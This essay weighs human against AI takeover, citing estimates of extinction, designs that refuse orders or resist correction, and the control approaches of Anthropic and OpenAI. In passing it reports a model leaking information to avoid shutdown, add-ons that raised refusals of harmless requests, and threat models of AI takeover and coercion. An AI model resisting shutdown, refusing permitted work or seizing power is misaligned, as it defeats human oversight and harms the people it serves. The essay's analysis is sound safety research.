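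*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* warns against relying on an AI to find people useful or interesting. People make art, for example, but an AI that wanted art could probably find better ways to get it.

These arguments show that an AI would need some motive to spare us, not that it would lack one. In Redwood Research's notes on deaths from AI takeover, Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85%. The AI might care a little about humans, or expect aliens who care about humans to reward it for keeping us alive. Keeping us alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It might still fail to do so because it was impatient, was racing other AIs, or neglected such a minor task.

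Greenblatt estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion would kill everyone. He adds about 5% for killing during the takeover and 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, which brings the chance of extinction to roughly 25%. He expects about half of all people to die on average, because many could die even if humanity survived.

A reader of the notes agreed with much of this reasoning but put the chance of a slight motive to spare people at no more than 10–15%, compared with Greenblatt's 85%. Greenblatt thinks such a motive would fail about one time in five, before allowing for AIs that care more strongly. The motive would therefore protect people in about 68% of takeovers on his estimate (0.85 × 0.8), but in only 12% on the reader's highest estimate (0.15 × 0.8). Both estimates are guesses about the minds of AIs that don't exist yet.

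Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, doubts that people would die passively as factories spread around them. He expects them to fight back and thinks a takeover would probably end in either relatively few deaths or extinction.

### Would a human ruler want everyone dead?

One critic of Forethought's note pointed out that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. Barnett replied that no ruler has ever been able to do without other people. Hitler murdered millions but protected his inner circle, whose help he needed to stay in power. Barnett finds it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could easily have replaced anyone on Earth with AIs or something else he preferred. Even if most conquerors were merely indifferent to human life, that wouldn't make them much safer than an AI that wants paperclips and is equally indifferent.

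Barnett also doubts that a ruler would ever feel he had enough. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. On that assumption, extra wealth matters less as a person gets richer, but he never stops wanting more.

The same formula also gives a reason for hope. If a ruler already had all the rest of the Sun's energy, taking the Earth's share as well would give him about 1.5 billion times less satisfaction than doubling his wealth, so even very faint goodwill would lead him to leave the Earth its share. Most people have that much goodwill towards somebody, but nobody knows whether an AI would have any.

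Barnett's scenario would be worse than any crime in history, but it would leave up to 400 million people alive. To match Greenblatt's 25% estimate for AI, one human takeover in four would have to end in extinction. That could happen if the ruler wanted machines to replace humanity, made a catastrophic mistake, or thought killing everyone was a religious duty. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to start a global pandemic to "redeem" humanity, according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, but few people have such aims. AI takeover is therefore probably much more likely to end in extinction, even if Greenblatt's estimate is several times too high.

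Barnett thinks leaving people alive but powerless would be ethically little better than extinction. The critic strongly disagreed, because survivors might still recover. If Barnett is right, people an AI spared would be in much the same position, and how survivors live would matter more than whether anyone survives.

### Who would want to create a hell?

An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any in history. Davidson thinks human rulers are more likely to cause it deliberately, through sadism or revenge, because an AI with alien values would have no interest in hurting anyone. *How likely are s-risks* describes an older worry that a mistake might reverse an AI's goals, so that it cared a lot about people but wanted the worst for them. Its author now worries particularly about an obedient superintelligence controlled by a sadist with no empathy.

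People can also inflict terrible suffering because they believe it is right. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines a fanatic as someone who is completely certain, divides humanity into good people and irredeemably evil ones, and is willing to use any means. Unlike a sadist, who usually wants something for himself, a fanatic may be willing to die for the cause.

By the essay's count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The exceptions were Leopold's Congo and the First World War. The ten atrocities account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in atrocities that each killed more than 100,000 people. The count depends on debatable choices, such as whether to treat the Second World War as one event or several, and it leaves out accidental famines.

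That omission helps explain why Herd, who blames mismanagement for far more deaths than malice, sees the same history differently. Both could be right about the past. But a superintelligent adviser could prevent accidental famines, while it would make deliberate cruelty easier. The essay therefore treats intentional killing as the better guide to what a ruler with advanced technology would do.

Its researchers also surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their criteria. They asked whether we should create hell, if it didn't exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They counted someone as a worrying case if that person agreed, chose "forever" when asked separately how long the most evil people should suffer, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. The share was 11% to 14% in the United States, Britain and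 Pakistan, and 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. A quarter of all participants thought that at least 7% of humanity, or about 560 million people, deserved unbearable pain forever.

These answers are poor evidence of what anyone would do with real power. The questions were abstract, many people contradicted themselves, and some may have rushed through for the money. Support for creating hell was only modestly correlated with sadism (0.25), so it may reflect a fairly ordinary belief in punishment. But the survey suggests that a ruler wouldn't need a very rare personality to find creating hell appealing.

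Christianity and Islam both reserve final judgement for God, and most believers would consider a man-made hell blasphemous. The essay's concern is fanatics who misread their religion or try to make its prophecies come true. For example, ISIS fought for the strategically unimportant town of Dabiq because it expected a final battle there. A sycophantic AI could even build a hell without an order, because its user believed one should exist. Secular fanatics could create a similar hell for traitors or class enemies.

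Such a ruler might not become less dangerous with time. The sources discussed in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* are malevolence and fanaticism. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a hypothetical theocrat who gains control of a superintelligence in 2040 after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. If it cared only about what he wanted, it might reshape the world to fit his beliefs instead. He might also think that improving himself meant becoming more devout.

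A dictator's cruelty might continue even after he had defeated his enemies. His followers might compete to prove their loyalty by proposing harsher punishments, and keep widening the definition of an enemy so that there was always someone left to punish.

Fanatics have fairly little power today. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly under fanatical rule, and together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. The essay very roughly estimates that 500 million to a billion people hold fanatical views. But fanatics such as Lenin and Mao came to power through violence, so fanatics may be more common among people who attempt coups than in the general population. A selfish conqueror would be much less dangerous than a fanatic in this respect. In a discussion of the essay, one commenter asked why "pure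 conquerors" would want to make anyone suffer forever.

Herd guesses that the chance of a truly horrible ruler is 1–10%, because he thinks very few people are extremely sadistic or lacking in empathy and almost everyone else would let go of their grudges over centuries of safety. But fanatics hate on principle, so safety wouldn't remove the reason for their hatred. If they have a realistic chance of seizing power, Herd's estimate may be too low. For someone who gives suffering enough weight, even a 1% chance could decide which takeover is worse.

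### How an AI could cause suffering anyway

Training might partly succeed, leaving an AI that cares about people in the wrong way. Yudkowsky and Soares give examples in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* An AI that wanted people to get what they wished for might grant their spiteful and vengeful wishes as well as their kind ones, filling their world with cruelty. Another might copy everyone's brain into a simulation and leave them alone there, where the first person to master the simulation would become its dictator for as long as the stars lasted.

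Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect that AI will never care about us even this much. If they are wrong, an AI that learned something about human values could be less likely to kill us but more likely to make us suffer than one that learned nothing. Greenblatt also says an AI might acquire strange preferences about people because they feature so heavily in its training. He thinks the resulting future could be worse than an empty universe, though probably much less bad than one designed to maximise suffering.

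AIs could also cause suffering by fighting each other. As Taylor explains in *Measurement Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk is mainly concerned with suffering that advanced AIs create deliberately during conflicts. For example, one AI might threaten to torture millions of simulated people unless a rival that cared about them surrendered. If the rival refused, the first AI might carry out the threat so that others would believe its future threats.

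Some AIs might be more willing to do this than others. Taylor lists spite, vengefulness, a taste for risk and a tendency to punish too harshly among the dangerous traits, and suggests studying whether training could produce them by accident. In a zero-sum game, an AI earns rewards by harming its opponent and might come to value the harm itself. Training an AI to resist exploitation might also make it too eager to punish. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* also treats spite as something training could favour. So even if Davidson is right that indifferent AIs wouldn't be cruel, an AI that took over might not be indifferent.

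Developers might be able to train spite out of an AI before it took over, even if they failed to make it obedient. Taylor notes that if the AI were obedient, an operator who wanted it to be spiteful would probably resist any attempt to change it. Conflict is less of a danger once a single ruler, human or AI, has defeated every rival, unless that ruler later meets aliens.

Digital minds could suffer even if nobody wanted them to. An AI might run enormous numbers of them as workers or in experiments and not care how they felt. If a civilisation spread across many stars ran 10¹⁸ digital workers and one in a million was in agony, a trillion minds would be suffering, nearly 1,800 times as many as in a hell that held 7% of humanity. But a fanatic with the same technology could make digital copies of his victims and would be trying to make them suffer as much as possible. *Long-term risks from ideological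 fanaticism* considers it plausible that deliberate harm accounts for most of the suffering we should expect in the future.

A human ruler might also mistreat digital minds, either because he didn't believe they could suffer or because their suffering was profitable. But if he had some empathy and learned they were suffering, he could order his AI to fix the problem, probably with little sacrifice. An indifferent AI would have no reason to fix it. A human takeover seems more likely to produce deliberate torture, while an AI takeover may be more likely to produce suffering through neglect. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of either to expect, so the ranking is much less certain for suffering than for extinction.

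### Would a human ruler make worse mistakes?

A ruler with decent values could still cause a disaster through incompetence. In Forethought's note, Davidson argues that humans are likelier to do so, and calls this "a very big deal". An AI that seized power by itself would have to be extremely clever, whereas a human would only need a clever AI to do it for him. Davidson lists five hazards without explaining them, but the basic problems are as follows:

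- A rival may threaten to do something terrible, and a ruler who gives in may invite more threats, while one who refuses may suffer the consequences.
- In a commitment game, each side tries to be the first to bind itself never to back down, which leads to disaster if both succeed.
- The ruler might be living in a computer simulation, and its creators might change it or switch it off because of what he did.
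- In acausal trade, two agents who can't communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will reason in the same way, and a ruler who predicts badly could give up a lot for nothing.
- According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, some technologies, such as a doomsday weapon that anyone could make, would destroy civilisation by default once someone discovered them.

Threats and commitment games matter most while a ruler has rivals, but dangerous inventions would be a problem even without rivals. An AI's skill at avoiding these disasters would benefit us only if it wanted a future we would value. An AI that planned to cover the galaxy in paperclips would do us no good by avoiding a destructive war with aliens.

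An AI might also be clever enough to take over without being wise enough to avoid disaster. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because they would be less confident of winning otherwise.

Davidson concedes that a human who followed AI advice could handle these hazards equally well. A selfish ruler would have good reason to listen, since a catastrophic mistake would hurt him too. But fanatics have a mixed record of accepting expert advice. Nazi Germany built the V-2 rocket, but its nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". Imperial Japan kept fighting after its navy was destroyed and Hiroshima was bombed, because its ideology treated surrender as a disgrace. A fanatical ruler might use AI to design weapons but ignore its advice to compromise.

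## Does guarding against one takeover make the other likelier?

Someone who can't decide which takeover would be worse can still try to prevent both. But an AI that does whatever its operators want is less likely to seize power for itself and more useful to an operator who wants to seize it.

### The alignment tradeoff

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, begin by treating this as a dilemma. They imagine AI that outperforms people at every kind of intellectual work and is powerful enough to dominate humanity. A misaligned AI would have a reason to do so, because power helps with almost any goal. An aligned AI would pursue the goals of whoever it is aligned with, and those people may want to dominate everyone else. A would-be dictator couldn't carry out a long plan with an AI that kept pursuing other goals, so solving alignment would remove one of his main obstacles.

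One objection is that a misaligned AI might settle for moderate power, since conquest has downsides as well as benefits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be very small for a vastly superior AI. Extra resources also remain useful for an open-ended goal such as "maximise pleasure", though not for one such as "have fun tonight". Another objection is that AI may have many competing habits instead of pursuing one goal consistently. But training selects habits that are useful, and grabbing power can be one of them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still accept that some misaligned systems might be much less dangerous than others.

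Whether aligned AI helps dictators depends partly on whom it is aligned with. An AI aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally would have no reason to help some of them crush the rest. Alignment also comes in degrees, so an AI might behave well enough not to take over but still be too hard to steer for a dictator to rely on. Another AI could be obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order and still be likely to seize power later.

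It also matters whether an AI's goals change when its operators change their minds. Suppose a president who respects the constitution buys an AI that shares his goals, and five years later he decides to stay in office illegally. An AI that keeps track of his wishes will help him. One that still holds his original goals won't, but it also won't adapt if he changes his mind for good reasons, so it may end up misaligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that a trade-off between the two dangers isn't logically necessary. Whether alignment makes misuse more likely depends on the methods developers use.

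### Which methods make misuse easier?

Some researchers think several of the main methods of preventing AI takeover make human takeover likelier. Training on human ratings aims to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make the model more useful to a malicious user, and harmlessness is supposed to stop him. But users keep finding prompts that get around it, and a small amount of further training can remove it. Developers can also use the same methods to instil bad values. In constitutional AI, a model replaces people in rating answers, following written principles. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", the 2022 paper that introduced the method, acknowledges that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

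Another method, representation engineering, alters a model's internal activity directly. Researchers can use it to make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, but they can also use it to make a model less honest or more inclined to seek power. Corrigibility has a similar drawback, because a model that accepts correction will accept it from whoever gains the authority to correct it.

How much a plotter can do with these methods depends on his access to the model. Anyone who can use the model can try to trick it with a prompt. Retraining it requires special permission from the developer, and altering its internal activity usually requires a copy of the model. The developer's staff can do all three, and a government may be able to force them to.

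Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives strange or deceptive requests, and about AI control, which tries to limit the damage a misaligned model could do. Neither gives anyone finer control over a model's goals. They propose a research programme called "worst-case AI safety" to find ways to prevent AI takeover without making models easier to steer. They don't suggest abandoning alignment, which could be worth pursuing even if it always made misuse somewhat more likely.

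Robustness protects better against criminals than against coups, though. It may stop a stranger from tricking a model, but the most likely coup leaders are chief executives and heads of state, who can have the model retrained.

A recent experiment has the same limitation. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, had Claude write about 18,000 stories and conversations illustrating the principles in its constitution. They used these to train small add-ons for several openly available models, none of them large. They also made add-ons from a handbook with no moral content, about careful work, and subtracted the effect of these from that of the first add-ons. Neither set of training texts included a harmful request.

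The best add-ons made the model they studied most closely about 30 percentage points more successful at resisting long, manipulative conversations. In a simulated office, these add-ons almost completely stopped it from leaking embarrassing information to avoid being shut down or to achieve its goal. So one kind of training reduced both misuse and misbehaviour. But the model also refused 10 to 18 percentage points more of the harmless requests and got worse at programming. The add-ons built from the handbook alone made the model easier to misuse.

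Whoever runs the model can turn the add-on's strength up or down at any time. This helps a company respond to a suspicious user, but a chief executive could just as easily use it to stop the principles from constraining him.

### Refusing an order and resisting correction

Designers can mix obedience with values in various ways. The table compares four designs, assuming that each works as intended:

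| Design | Risk of AI takeover | Risk of human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys its operator in everything | Low | High, since the operator only has to give the order |
| Obeys, but refuses to help anyone seize power | Low | Lower, unless the plotter can retrain it |
| Acts on good values, but lets people stop and retrain it | Low | Lower, unless the plotter can retrain it |
| Acts on good values and resists any change to them | Higher, since it may decide that it ought to rule | Low |

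The two intermediate designs rely on the difference between refusing an order and resisting correction. A soldier who won't fire on a crowd but lets his officers arrest him has refused without mutinying. His officers then have to find someone else to fire, and the next soldier may refuse too. But a plotter who controls an AI's training can replace every copy of the AI at once with a version that doesn't refuse. The AI could prevent this only by resisting retraining, and then nobody could fix its mistakes either. Neither intermediate design can solve this problem by itself, so a lot depends on who is allowed to retrain the AI.

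Readers of Davidson's LessWrong post on coups argued about how far down the table to go. One rejected value-aligned AI because people would be stuck with it if its values were terrible. The reader also thought a powerful one would probably start by taking over, since many people would always disagree with its values and it would have no other way to enforce them. Someone replied that an AI that refuses to help build a bomb or stage a coup already has some values, and that these refusals seem like a good idea. But the replier thought that as AI gets smarter and plotters try harder to deceive it, teaching it to recognise a coup will mean teaching it more and more about right and wrong. This would eventually become unsafe too, the replier thought, unless developers got better at teaching values.

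That makes the second design hard to separate from the third. A president who calls out troops during a disputed election might be defending the constitution or overthrowing it, and an AI needs some idea of what makes power legitimate in order to refuse to help only with the overthrow.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen

Anthropic's choice is close to the third design. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith count a global takeover among the most catastrophic outcomes. The takeover could be by AIs whose goals run contrary to humanity's, or by a group of people using AI to seize power illegitimately, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself".

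The constitution prioritizes human oversight, which means that Claude shouldn't undermine people with proper authority when they act as a check on it, for example by telling it to stop. This "does not mean blind obedience, including towards Anthropic". Claude can therefore refuse to help Anthropic's managers stage a coup, but it shouldn't prevent them from switching it off.

Two of the constitution's caveats limit this protection. Askell and Carlsmith expect it to change in important ways, and it covers only the Claude models meant for general access. Anthropic also has specialised models that don't fully fit it, and a plotter inside the company would presumably want one of those.

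One critic thinks the constitution is wrong to oppose all takeovers, because AI might advance in a way that lets one winner take everything and is hard to prevent. In that case, an AI developer that refused to take power might leave it to someone worse. But anyone plotting a takeover can justify it to themselves the same way, and those who most need to be stopped may find the argument most convincing.

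OpenAI gives more weight to what people ask for. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, now has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, says that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". "Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of this approach", OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers who build on its models give instructions within those limits, and users give instructions within the limits developers set.

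OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be making moral judgments for a great many people. The new version of its Model Spec may change less than the list of values in it suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers it similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice.

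Some people who work on AI safety prefer OpenAI's approach. They worry that Anthropic gives Claude long-term goals of its own, which might lead it to undermine human control for the greater good. A LessWrong commenter doubted that this makes much difference, because both companies' models will probably end up with long-term goals, Claude from its training and OpenAI's models from their instructions.

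The risk of human takeover is a reason to prefer Anthropic's approach. If the person giving the orders is plotting a takeover, a model that starts from human intent is restrained only by its fixed limits, which OpenAI writes. Claude is meant to have values that would make it refuse even if nobody had foreseen the plot. The approaches differ less in practice, because OpenAI also wants its models to use judgement and Anthropic also sets fixed rules. Either company could still weaken these safeguards by retraining its models.

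### Should a few people have the strongest AI, or everyone?

If a plotter can always retrain his own AI, it might help if other people had equally good AI to stop him. Herd and cousin_it mainly debated this idea. Both assumed the AI would be obedient, and both would prefer that nobody built such an AI, or that it acted on good values.

Herd prefers to keep AI in as few hands as possible once it could take over the world, invent terrible weapons or quickly build a better AI that could. He is happy for today's openly available models, and the next generation, to spread. He compares access to the most powerful AI to having a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. The more people who have one, the more likely it is that one of them is vicious enough to use it, and whoever attacks first might win everything. Governments could prevent this only by watching everybody, which would concentrate power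 anyway.

If everyone on Earth had such an AI and one person in a million tried to use it to destroy or conquer the world, there would be 8,000 attempts. For a 99% chance that they all fail, each attempt must have less than about a 1 in 800,000 chance of getting past the world's defences.

Cousin_it thinks the defences would be good, because everyone else's technology improves too. Somebody's AI can find a cure for a virus made in a basement, a police drone can shoot down an assassin's drone, and a large security agency can stop a hacker. Building nuclear weapons still takes a state's resources. He also believes that spreading power to the people it affects has usually gone well, and gives the example of India, which he says had regular famines under British rule and none after independence. Ordinary people could use a modest AI to look after themselves and to resist the powerful on a small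 scale.

A critic in the comments replied that cousin_it was betting that defence would work against every weapon anyone might invent, when a single exception could be disastrous. Cousin_it agreed that someone might find such a weapon, but thought a stronger AI elsewhere might foresee it. He considered the danger from a few all-powerful rulers much more certain.

Despite his optimism about secure rulers, Herd says he would be undecided between the two policies if it weren't for misaligned AI. When more people race to develop powerful AI, it is more likely that one of them will build an AI that takes over by itself. He therefore favors restricting access largely to prevent AI takeover, and he accepts a greater risk of human takeover in return.

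Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find the effects of openly releasing powerful models hard to predict. Once anyone can download and retrain a model, its developer can't keep it aligned or stop criminals from using it. But open release also lets independent researchers study the model's safety, and it makes power less concentrated.

This argument also mixes up being able to use AI with being able to control it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company doesn't want AI's benefits or control "concentrated in the hands of a few". A billion people can share the benefits of a model by using it through a company's website, but the company still controls it. If its chief executive attempted a coup, he could cut them all off. To resist him, people would need AI that he couldn't disable, but Herd wants to prevent them from having that kind of access to the most powerful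 systems.

One reader of the debate suggested keeping roughly the present arrangement, in which companies sell access to most people who can pay but restrict dangerous uses. The reader wanted the restrictions chosen more democratically and the AI made much harder for a company, a hacker or a head of state to seize. This would give most people the benefits without the weapons. The proposal depends on institutions that can stop the company and the government, so it has the same weakness as the intermediate designs.

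### What a race does to both risks

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China would leave less time to solve alignment and would draw money and researchers away from it. The race would also make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety, and secrecy would make public debate more difficult. They quote a warning that officials afraid of falling behind might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". If many developers decide separately whether a system is safe to build, the least cautious one determines whether it gets built.

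Secrecy helps human plotters as well, because outsiders can't object to what they don't know about. A race also leaves less time to settle whose orders military AI should refuse. Companies have a commercial reason to cut corners, since customers pay for AI that does what they ask.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race towards superintelligence because a comfortable lead would give it time to make its AI safe. He also feared that superintelligence could allow totalitarian rule to last. Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home. They add that the plan assumes China wouldn't start a war to prevent such a monopoly and the United States would use its lead to work on safety. They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, but think that American talk of a race could provoke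 one.

Ways of slowing an AI race differ in how they affect the risk of human takeover. Merging every American project into one would end the competition between them and might leave more time for safety work, but it would also remove rivals that could check someone plotting a takeover. An agreement among several projects to slow down would provide more time without giving any of them a monopoly, but it would be harder to negotiate and verify.

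### Would a human takeover at least prevent the other kind?

Davidson wrote on LessWrong that preventing coups would deserve a lot of work even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A commenter replied that a successful coup would end the race that causes much of the danger from AI. The commenter concluded that if human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and AI takeover all of it, anyone who thinks AI takeover has more than a 10% chance should welcome a coup.

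The reader who thought a coup would make it easier for a misaligned AI to betray the plotter replied that if the AI hands the plotter power instead, that suggests alignment was going well and an AI takeover was already unlikely. Either way, the coup does little to protect people from misaligned AI.

Suppose that alignment works in 70 out of 100 possible worlds, and that AI takes over in the other 30 whether or not there is a coup. Without coups, the average loss is 30% of the future's value. With a coup in every world, the 70 safe worlds each lose a tenth of their value and the other 30 still lose everything, so the average loss rises to 37%. To break even, the coups would have to prevent about a quarter of the AI takeovers, perhaps by stopping a reckless race before anyone built misaligned AI. That is most plausible if the plotter is far ahead of every rival. If human takeover is about as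 bad as AI takeover or worse, as Davidson suspects, there is no case for welcoming it.

### Measures that work against both

Davidson told the same commenter that he doesn't think reducing the risk of human takeover typically increases the risk of AI takeover, though he would check each measure separately. Several seem to reduce both:

- **Audits for hidden aims.** Investigators who search a model for secret loyalty to its developer's chief executive may also discover a goal that nobody gave it.
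- **Monitoring of AI at work.** Unexplained payments or messages are suspicious whether a model is acting for itself or for its boss.
- **Security around training.** This can stop an insider from tampering with a model and a thief from stealing it, and it makes it harder for a misaligned model to interfere with the training of its successor.
- **Openness about capabilities.** Legislators and rival companies can't prepare for a system they have never heard of.

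Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add risk assessments by outsiders with full access to the model, clear legal liability for harm, and rules requiring companies to know who their customers are. They expect such measures to affect misuse more than a sudden AI takeover, because society can do little about a hostile superintelligence once it is loose. The measures have to work before release to guard against AI takeover.

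AI companies could also make fewer models that never refuse requests. These "helpful-only" models are useful for safety tests, but an insider plotting a takeover could use them too. A commenter on Davidson's post suggested never producing them. Someone replied that this was plausible, and that companies could instead make one for a specific test and delete it afterwards.

Sharing oversight among several bodies would help with the retraining problem. Suppose a developer needs approval from a regulator, a court and an independent auditor before it can change a powerful model's basic values. If each has a 10% chance of going along with a plot, and they decide independently, the chance that all three do is 0.1%. If the president appoints the heads of all three, it could be nearly 10%. Requiring all three to agree before anyone could switch off a misbehaving model would be dangerous in an emergency.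 It would be safer to require several approvals to change a model's values and only one to stop it, even though a single official could then shut down a useful system for bad reasons.

The people in charge of these measures can also abuse them. A commenter warned that leaders who fear a coup may put their own allies in charge of AI companies, so that anyone who seizes power will be on their side. A leader who did this would make a human takeover easier in the name of preventing one, and those allies might be less willing than independent auditors to report that the AI was hiding something.

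## Is it a mistake to rank the two?

Some people would rather work against both takeovers than decide which is worse. They have several reasonable objections to ranking them.

### Too many kinds of ruler

We may learn little from knowing whether human or AI takeover is better on average if the possible rulers within each group differ enough. A human ruler could be a fanatic or a vain but kindly billionaire, and an AI ruler could aim to help people or to make paperclips. One commenter on Forethought's note expected the two kinds of takeover to have "pretty similar distributions of outcomes".

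The earlier bell-curve model shows how much the groups can overlap. In one version, AIs that seize power score +0.1 for values on average and humans score −0.9. The AIs lead by one point, but their own scores have a spread of about three points, so a randomly picked human ruler would have better values than a randomly picked AI about 37% of the time.

Averages can still be useful. An insurer who knows nothing about two drivers except their ages will charge a 19-year-old more than a 45-year-old, even though plenty of teenagers drive well. People deciding now which takeover to work against are in a similar position, because they don't know who or what would seize power. Once they know more about a particular person or AI, they should rely on that knowledge instead of the average.

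They may also be able to influence who ends up in charge. Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), a longer essay that accompanied his debate with cousin_it, suggests putting a lot of effort into the 2028 US presidential election. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) If rulers within each group, human or AI, differ more than the two groups do, replacing a bad candidate with a better one might do more good than making one kind of takeover less likely and the other more likely.

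The two groups also overlap. Another commenter on the note pointed out that a human who took over would observe and decide almost everything through AI, while an AI that took over would have been designed by humans and would start out inside a human organisation. The ranking still holds despite this objection, but it is useful only in clear cases where nobody yet knows who the ruler would be.

### Too little evidence

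In 2023, Greenblatt guessed that people he might trust had spent less than three working years on this question, and in 2026 Herd still found little careful work on it. Davidson posted the first version of Forethought's note as rough notes because he didn't expect to get a chance to tidy them up.

More work might not help much, because nobody has observed an AI with decisive power or a person whose power was completely secure. Herd says even the record of past dictators offers "only tangential evidence".

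Many decisions need only a rough ranking, though. Suppose again that a new research team could cut the chance of human takeover by 0.3 percentage points or the chance of AI takeover by 0.1 points. It should work on preventing human takeover unless AI takeover would destroy more than three times as much value. The team can be unsure which takeover is worse and still be fairly sure that the difference isn't that large.

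Researchers can gather better evidence on some points, such as whether training a model to resist correction also makes it crueller. There is too little evidence to rank the two takeovers confidently, but people can still act on a tentative ranking if they are willing to revise it.

### Futures without a takeover

Someone asked to choose between a human dictator and an AI dictator can reasonably answer "neither". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human can be trusted with that much power. In *All Watched Over* (2026), an AI safety researcher argues that no single human or AI should be in charge, and credits America's success to its checks and balances, since its presidents haven't all been exceptionally good or intelligent. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that different groups may divide up the future's resources, so the future could fall somewhere between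 nearly perfect and nearly worthless.

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want. One reason is that people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another, which may matter more, is that these systems have always needed human work and thought to run. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent.

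For example, a shopper can buy coffee because she has money, and she has money because somebody pays her to work. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, pay for labour had made up about 60% of American economic output for over a century, and consumer spending was about 70%. People therefore did much of the work and decided what most of it was for. If AI can do their jobs better and more cheaply, most money will no longer go to workers, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want.

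This could happen without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that lets AI make faster decisions. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take over, which would leave employers more dependent on AI. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would, like an oil state, have less reason to fund schools or let people vote. AIs could also keep spreading an ideology after it had ruined all its human followers, whereas in the past such ideologies tended to die out with the people who held them.

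Each of these changes makes the others harder to stop. Voters might ask the government to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI can use their growing wealth to influence the government and the voters. In a milder outcome, people become richer than ever while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

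Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI did just what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent it, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would. Hadshar's slower route to human takeover leaves a few oligarchs in charge, but under gradual disempowerment even the owners might lose control, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for them to supervise.

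David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, drew a historical parallel in an interview written up by Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. The parallel is only partly worrying, since the wealth went to other people. Gradual disempowerment also depends on AI replacing nearly all human work, and people with loyal AI advisers might get enough warning to organise against it. But a warning is of limited use to a company or country that would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

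The two takeovers can be ranked even if other futures are possible, just as a doctor can consider a stroke worse than a heart attack without thinking that every patient must have one or the other. But the other futures matter when deciding what to prevent. Suppose that a free society would achieve 40% of the future's possible value, an AI takeover 15%, a human takeover 10% and gradual disempowerment 5%. Preventing a human takeover then gains 30 points if people stay free and 5 points if an AI takes over instead, but loses 5 points if people slowly lose control. The future that replaces the human takeover matters far more than the 5-point gap between the two takeovers.

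One reader of Davidson's post about the coups report argued that a successful coup is a sign that alignment was going well. If so, preventing the coup would probably have left either a free society or a slowly disempowered one. Anyone setting priorities has to consider these alternatives as well as the ranking.

### An excuse to seize power

A ranking could also encourage dangerous behaviour. Someone who decides that a human dictator would be worse than an AI might stop worrying about AI takeover, or even welcome it. One commenter thought the arguments in Forethought's note made effective accelerationism, a movement that favours building AI as fast as possible, sound "a lot less crazy". Another person replied that accelerationists refuse to think about AI takeover rather than argue for it. According to this person, accelerationists used to warn that AI safety advocates would trap everyone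 in stagnation, and now warn that China will impose a totalitarian dystopia unless American AI wins.

People who fear the wrong human ruler may also decide to seize power first. *All Watched Over* warns against the belief that the "good guys must win" and that the end justifies the means. It acknowledges that there really were Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and that the US National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. But it argues that, in hindsight, the safety gained wasn't worth the freedom lost.

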